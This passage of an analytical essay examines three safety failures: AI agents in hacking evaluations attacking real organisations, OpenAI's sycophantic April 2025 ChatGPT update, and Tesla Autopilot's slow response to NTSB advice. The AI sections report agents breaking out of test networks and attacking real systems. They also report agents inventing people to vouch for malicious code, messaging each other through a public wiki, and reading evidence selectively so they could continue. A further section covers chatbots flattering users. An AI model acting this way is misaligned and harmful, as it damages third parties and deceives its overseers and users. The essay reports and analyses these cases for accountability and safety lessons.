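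Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted the evidence selectively so that they could continue. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of that incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

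The two diagnoses call for different fixes. Other labs that read only the July report could reasonably have secured their networks and left their models unchanged. Anthropic says that wanting to publish quickly limited its early analysis. Publishing early was probably still right, because Irregular and the other labs needed to know about the open connection long before anyone could explain the models' behavior.

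### Deliberate access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began a hacking evaluation on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in all. Unlike the labs using Irregular, AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose. It also turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

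According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so apparently nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

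On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI's responders had let an evaluation continue after a comparable alert in June. AISI's decision was easier, however, because its staff quickly found an attempted attack on a real project.

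The hour measures only how fast AISI reacted. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

AISI had given the agents network access so that they could download tools and work under conditions close to those of a human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had a fix available. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that setup.

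AISI's decision to allow internet access in these tests seems to have been reasonable at first and to have become riskier with each new model. As in normalization of deviance, earlier tests without trouble had made the arrangement seem safe. But the Challenger engineers kept accepting damage that their own standards ruled out, whereas internet access was AISI's normal practice for this kind of test.

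The broader lesson of OpenAI's disclosure, that a persistent agent with a very hard task may attack whatever it can reach, applied to AISI even more directly than to the labs. But OpenAI had described agents escaping from a closed environment, so a tester who had left the environment open could easily conclude that the disclosure was not relevant to their own tests.

AISI also didn't know that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, which Anthropic knew by July 24. AISI began running the same model with open internet access the next day, and Anthropic didn't publish its findings until July 30. Anthropic's account mentions notifying Irregular and the affected organizations, but not other bodies that were testing the model. A private message to those bodies on July 24 would have taken little effort and might have prevented the incident.

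### What outsiders brought to light

OpenAI's agents had also been active on public websites in the spring. On September 4, four researchers published evidence of about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used the wiki to exchange messages while working on research tasks. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

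Later that month, three of the same researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* had described an attack in which hundreds of malicious packages appeared over two days, and the registry stopped accepting new users. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that both reports concern the same attack.

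The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites for activity by OpenAI's agents. In October it reported unauthorized edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison noted that the edits seemed to have begun on May 12, a day after the first edits on the German wiki.

| Incident | When agents acted | Who found it | Who learned privately | When the public learned |
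|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, at Irregular | From January | Anthropic, in July and August | Irregular and those affected, from July 27 | July 30; the January case later |
| OpenAI's model, at Irregular | Not stated | Irregular | OpenAI, July 29 | August 4 |
| Muse Spark, at Irregular | Not stated | Irregular | Meta, late July | August 5 |
| Gemini, at Irregular | May | Irregular | Google, late July | September 18 |
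| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at AISI | July 25–28 | AISI, July 28 | OpenAI, August 3; GitHub, before publication | By August 4 |
| OpenAI's agents, on DSEwiki | From about May 11 | Outside researchers | Not stated | September 4 |
| OpenAI's agents, on RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | Not stated | September |

Only AISI detected its incident within days. The other incidents with known dates took about two months or more to discover, and the people who found them were either searching old records or working outside the company responsible. OpenAI may have known about some of its agents' activity on public sites before September, but it has not given a date.

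### Whether to publish a near miss

Google had known about its incidents for about seven weeks when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It told the newspaper that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it identified its target as real. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also reports that Google did not think disclosure was required.

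Google has a reasonable argument for not making another public announcement. It had made sure that the three companies knew, Irregular had repaired the fault, and other labs had already described it publicly. Engineers would have learned little about the connection from another announcement. But it would have shown that the fault had affected a fourth major lab, and added useful evidence about how different models behave when they find that a target is real.

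Google's reason is weaker as a general rule, because a company that publishes only harmful incidents will never publish a near miss. Gemini also stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems. OpenAI's disclosure in July was valuable because it prompted other people to look, and it would have been just as valuable if Hugging Face had lost nothing.

Labs have an incentive to stay silent about near misses. Publishing one mostly benefits competitors, who can check their own systems, while the lab gets the bad publicity. The early disclosures caused a wave of concern and came as US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Disclosure can also make people suspicious. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the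 incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the new models were.

Publishing also has some advantages for the company. Anthropic used its July report to explain at length why its incidents differed from OpenAI's. But a company gets this advantage only if it speaks first, and Meta and Google both confirmed their incidents after journalists had learned of them. Irregular had a different reason to wait, since the labs are its customers. It held back its account until everyone involved had commented publicly.

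Companies can also disclose only part of what happened. In October, Anthropic described more activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two people who knew about the incidents told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't clearly fit any of these categories. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, and that the reports go to regulators, not the public. A lab could therefore meet every deadline without the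 public hearing about an incident.

Labs also run many of these tests before a model goes on the market, so the EU AI Act's duties have not yet begun. One of the Claude models at Irregular was a research prototype that Anthropic does not plan to release generally. A break-in by such a model can do as much damage as one by a commercial product, but the law treats them differently.

OpenAI has tried to fill some of the gap voluntarily. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can now flag a suspected case for review and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. OpenAI intends to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines would be a large improvement, since the six incidents it disclosed alongside the new process included one from the previous October. But they don't cover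 larger investigations, which follow a slower track. OpenAI says that track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, which would probably include a break-in at another company.

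## The overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025

Most of the AI labs whose test agents reached real systems found out weeks or months later, but OpenAI had some warning before it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. Some of its testers said the new version felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Within days, users complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

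Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear. It does little damage when someone wants praise for a poem, but one expert told Fortune (2025) that a sycophantic model can also confirm mistaken beliefs about health or money.

### What researchers knew by 2023

Developers commonly train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them, the assistant learns to agree.

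In 2021, Cotra warned in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* that training could produce "sycophants," models that pursue human approval above all else. In 2022, a team led by Ethan Perez tested Anthropic's models for this behavior by stating a user's views before asking a multiple-choice question. Larger models repeated the user's view more often. Training on human feedback did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

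The next year, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to plain falsehoods, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected such sums nearly every time, but they tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed them. Training the models further on examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth was a partial remedy, and it took only six hours on 512 chips even for the largest model. Afterwards the larger models rejected the false sums almost perfectly, but they improved only modestly on questions of opinion.

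*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, October 2023) was the study most relevant to OpenAI, because the five assistants it tested included the company's own GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistant apologized and changed its answer to India.

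To find the cause, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that people would prefer an answer. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

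They then used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare responses that corrected a user's misconception with responses that persuasively endorsed it. The model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

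These findings did not make a disaster certain. Wei and colleagues note in a footnote that ChatGPT showed no significant sycophancy in their preliminary experiments. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found, across three sets of human preferences, that people favored validating answers only slightly on average, and often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. Someone who read the research in early 2025 would have had good reason to test for sycophancy before giving users' approval more weight in training, but could not have predicted how bad the result would be.

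### How the update reached users

OpenAI had already instructed its models "don't be sycophantic" in the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* reports that members of the company's model behavior team told The Verge in February 2025 that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise."

The fullest account of the launch is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published on May 2. The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in several ways at once. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

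A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 points and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks make up a share *w* of the total reward, the flattering answer scores higher when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, which means *w* > 1/3.

In a hypothetical example, training favors honesty when clicks make up 30% of the reward but flattery when they make up 40%, even though the main signal still counts for more. The example shows how an adjustment that looks minor to engineers can reverse what a model learns.

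The finished update went through four kinds of checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behavior generally had good results. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Finally, in-house experts talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check," and some said its behavior felt slightly off.

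None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

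*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested several versions of the update on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate at which users came back had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. The model behavior team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the model behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

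This is hard to reconcile with the postmortem, which says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion happened outside the formal review. In that case, the people approving the launch may have received a vaguer objection than the testers could have given.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality." When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each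 week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. The postmortem describes its responses as "more balanced," but Altman had written that the last couple of updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying," and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it.

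The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place. OpenAI did not release a much less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

### Why the number won

An A/B test gives a precise answer to a question that managers already care about. Suppose 100,000 people use each version of a chatbot, and 50% return the next day with the old version and 51% with the new one. If the versions were equally attractive, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 tests. The manager can be confident that the new version brings more people back, and can estimate what the extra visits are worth.

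A tester who feels that the model is "off" cannot measure that feeling, and there is no agreed point at which it should stop a launch. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger in the cold had the same difficulty because they could not show at what temperature the joint would fail. Objectors have to prove there is a problem, while supporters of the launch only have to point to the results.

The precision is misleading, though, because a larger trial only shows with more certainty that people like the product. If they like it partly because it flatters them, adding users makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting tests and trial data overrule the vibe checks.

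Such a trial is also unlikely to detect rare harms. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At that rate, a group of 100,000 would include about 70 such people. If a new version raised the number by 10%, the group would include seven more, too few to distinguish from chance. Among 500 million users, the same increase would affect 35,000 people. In April 2025 OpenAI would have missed even a large increase, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

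A test for sycophancy might not have stopped the launch. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler says that OpenAI should have had such tests but wonders what they would have shown. The tests that Sharma and colleagues released mostly measure whether a model changes its answers to suit the user, which is different from praising a bad business idea. OpenAI also already tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block releases. It might have weighed a bad sycophancy score against the rise in daily use rather than treating it as a reason to stop the launch.

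### Was it a reasonable bet?

OpenAI's best defense is that testers have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and a company that stopped whenever a tester was uneasy would release very little. Judging this defense requires knowing how many of the earlier updates testers had doubted, and OpenAI did not include that number in its postmortem.

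Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy enough to object to 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 flawed ones and 27 sound ones. Their objections would be wrong about three-quarters of the time, and managers could easily get used to overruling them. Yet an update that drew an objection would have a 23% chance of a serious flaw (8 out of 35), more than twice the usual risk. Delaying it to look for the flaw would be worthwhile if the delay did less than about a quarter of the harm it could prevent.

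Delaying the April 2025 update would probably have done OpenAI little harm. ChatGPT already worked, and OpenAI considered the update so subtle that it did not plan to announce it. The testers' doubts also gave OpenAI an idea of what to look for. It might well have found the problem by spending a few days asking the model about bad business plans, since ordinary users found it over a weekend.

Launching first and watching what happens is also defensible, because OpenAI was able to undo the change within a day. At the TED2025 conference that month, Altman argued more generally that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are fairly low. This works for mistakes that users notice and complain about. HH was so flattering that people mocked it, but someone who believes a chatbot's praise has no reason to report it. GG, which was less conspicuous, stayed in use.

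Incentives are a more likely explanation for the launch than lost information. The people who approved it knew that testers had doubts, even if they did not hear every detail. They also could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had built a test in 2022 and outside researchers had published their own. By waiting, the company risked losing a version that users liked and came back to.

Later reporting suggests that this pressure went beyond one update. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes a training method based on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were very popular. Engineers kept using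 the method for later updates even though some staff had warned against relying on it too much.

### Harm and the lawsuits

The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern GPT-4o's behavior over many months, so the four days of HH are only a small part of them. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued that August, and seven other parties sued in November, PolitiFact reports.

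HH cannot have caused his death. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) says that he died on the day Altman spoke at TED2025. It cites a recording of the talk published on April 15, ten days before OpenAI finished releasing the update. He may have last used GG, the version that OpenAI restored two weeks after his death.

Florida filed that complaint on June 1, 2026, becoming the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic in order to draw users into longer conversations and more expensive subscriptions. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week before GPT-4o's original release in May 2024 so that it could launch a day ahead of Google. Lawyers in private cases make similar arguments. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the April update made GPT-4o "overly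 supportive but disingenuous."

On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states, asking about sycophancy among other things (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

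| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The April update was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI launched it despite testers' doubts | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Staff were discussing sycophancy on Slack before the launch | Three employees, to the New York Times | Reported; not in the postmortem |
| Users returned more often to the new version | Four employees, to the New York Times | Reported; OpenAI confirms only that trial users seemed to like it |
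| OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose | Florida | Alleged; OpenAI says the April behavior was unintended |
| ChatGPT caused or contributed to particular deaths | Families and states | Alleged |

The claim about intent is the weakest of these. Florida's complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025, but Sharma and colleagues had measured it in GPT-4 two years earlier, and it was against OpenAI's own rules for the model. It is easier to show that OpenAI knew of the risk and accepted it while pursuing other goals. The eight states also argue that the harm was foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

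A former insider gives them some support on that point. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. She told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her warning was about vulnerable people relying on chatbots, not about this update, but it makes the later cases harder to call a surprise.

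Causation is much harder to establish. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had crises whatever it said. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more.

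### New launch rules and old metrics

In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on qualitative judgments, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes.

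OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative grounds directly addresses its April mistake. It is a step toward the advance commitment that Kroll and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubt must be to block a launch or who can insist on a delay. Managers under pressure could still dismiss a doubt as too weak.

Later tests suggest that the product improved. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These tests concerned people in distress, so they are only indirect evidence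 about everyday flattery. In August 2026 OpenAI added a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but Common Sense Media said in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the older model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange," telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By December Altman was asking staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," according to the Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted. Those signals included the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

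## Tesla Autopilot and the safety board's recommendations

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of releasing it. Tesla can also update its cars over the internet, but it took years to act on a warning about Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In September 2017 a federal safety board told Tesla and five other carmakers how to make such systems harder to misuse. Tesla didn't recall Autopilot until December 2023, after more people had died in crashes like the one that led to the board's advice.

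### An inattentive driver on the wrong road

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over.

People are bad at monitoring automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, cites research on this problem from 1993 onward in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla judged a driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, but the weight of a resting hand was enough to register, so a driver could be looking at something else.

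Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. Yet the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings. Crossing traffic is common on ordinary roads, and Autopilot could not reliably detect it, so only an attentive driver could prevent a collision with a crossing truck.

### The 2016 crash and the board's advice

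On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S traveling at 74 mph on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total. The car displayed seven warnings, and a brief touch of the wheel was enough to clear each one.

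The NTSB found that the truck driver failed to yield and the Tesla driver relied too heavily on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Tesla had already changed the software by then. On the Williston car, the first warning could take up to five minutes at highway speed. An update in September 2016 cut this to two or three minutes. After three warnings, it also disabled Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. But at speeds between 8 and 45 mph, drivers on roads that Tesla considered suitable could still go ten minutes without a warning. A United Nations rule due to take effect in 2018 would require one after 15 seconds.

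A year after that update, the NTSB recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41) and develop better ways to sense whether the driver was paying attention (H-17-42). In H-17-38, it recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, develop a way to check that carmakers had followed H-17-41.

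The technology for both changes existed. Tesla's software already used map data to classify roads and capped the car's speed on some of them. Cadillac's 2018 CT6 had a camera that tracked the driver's head.

But the NTSB could not order anyone to use it. Its chairman told the Senate that the board is not a regulator and does not set operating standards or certify equipment (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*). Federal law also bars its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages over those accidents. NHTSA can set binding standards and force a carmaker to fix a defect.

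Five of the six companies told the NTSB what they were doing about both recommendations. Tesla argued that limits on where a system operates do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. Tesla gave no formal answer about driver monitoring. Duffy (2020) reported that it had gone 882 days without responding, and *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reported that the board was still waiting in October 2021.

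The other companies' replies do not prove that the recommendations made their cars safer. Volvo, for example, had announced plans for eye tracking before the NTSB published its report.

### Three more crashes

In January 2018 a Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. Autopilot, no longer detecting anything ahead, accelerated toward the 80 mph the driver had set, and the car hit the fire truck at about 31 mph. Nobody reported an injury. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Autopilot had detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds in 29 minutes. It had not detected them in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, but it gave no warning because the car had slowed to a speed at which Tesla allowed ten minutes without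 detected hands. By August 2019 Tesla had reduced that interval to two minutes.

Two months later a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane at a highway exit in Mountain View, California, and struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* again cited ineffective monitoring of the driver, among other causes.

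The third crash was nearly identical to the one in Williston. On March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 traveling at 69 mph went under a truck crossing the highway. The crash tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists among the contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could run and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits.

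If Tesla had followed H-17-41, Autopilot would not have been available on the road in Delray Beach. The driver might still have been inattentive, but he would have had to steer the car himself. Restricting Autopilot by road type would have made no difference in Culver City or Mountain View, because both crashes happened on freeways, where it would still have been allowed. Better driver monitoring could have helped in all three crashes.

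### The regulator changes its mind

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect in the car's crash-avoidance systems (NHTSA, *Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). When the safety board asked it in recommendation H-17-38 to check carmakers' safeguards, NHTSA first replied that it had no plans to. In June 2020 it called the idea "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" (NHTSA, 2020). It also declined the board's request to evaluate Autopilot for defects, writing that it had not determined that an investigation was warranted.

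NHTSA had some good reasons for not acting on the board's recommendations. The law requires its standards to be objective and practicable, carmakers' systems differed widely, and software updates kept changing them. Testing whether a system stays within its limits in every kind of weather, light and traffic would be very hard. But in the fatal Florida crashes, the relevant limit was the type of road, which a car can check on a map. NHTSA also argued, much as Tesla did, that a Level 2 system relies on an attentive driver. The board objected that drivers predictably stop paying attention.

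In August 2021, 14 months after that letter, NHTSA opened a new investigation into crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles parked on the road. The agency had always said it would use its power over defects if it saw a pattern, so in practice it waited until there were enough crashes to form one.

Tesla responded quickly to this investigation, at least in part. In late September it sent cars an update that helped Autopilot recognize parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA then asked why the company had not declared a recall, according to *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021). A recall is a formal admission of a safety defect, and the filing gives regulators a defect and a remedy that they can check. The company can still make the repair over the internet.

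NHTSA later broadened its investigation to examine whether Autopilot itself undermined drivers' supervision. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly happened with Autopilot on. It excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear or Autopilot had not been fully engaged. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

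NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet. The drivers who crashed had met Tesla's own test of engagement. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use with few restrictions.

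NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on October 16, 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On December 12, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million vehicles. The recall added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer or used it away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, as Teslarati reported. It addressed H-17-42 but only partly met H-17-41, since drivers could still use Autosteer on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.

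### Did the recall work?

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a query into whether the recall had been adequate. It listed 20 crashes of the kinds that had concerned it and asked Tesla for data by July 1.

In the year or so before September 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three categories, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall work out to a lower rate, between four and five a month. The recall may have prevented many crashes, but some reports had probably not yet arrived. In October 2025, the agency wrote to Tesla about numerous crashes that the company had reported several months or more after they happened (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). A fair comparison would also need the miles people drove on Autopilot in each period, which the NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report.

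### The Florida verdict

On April 25, 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. As he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured. Neither had chosen to rely on Autopilot, so the harm to them was an externality of other people's decisions.

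On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to $243 million.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible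 and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The appeal was pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Tesla may pay less even if it loses. It says an agreement made before the trial limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, for a total of $172 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the whole $129 million, which would leave the full award in place.

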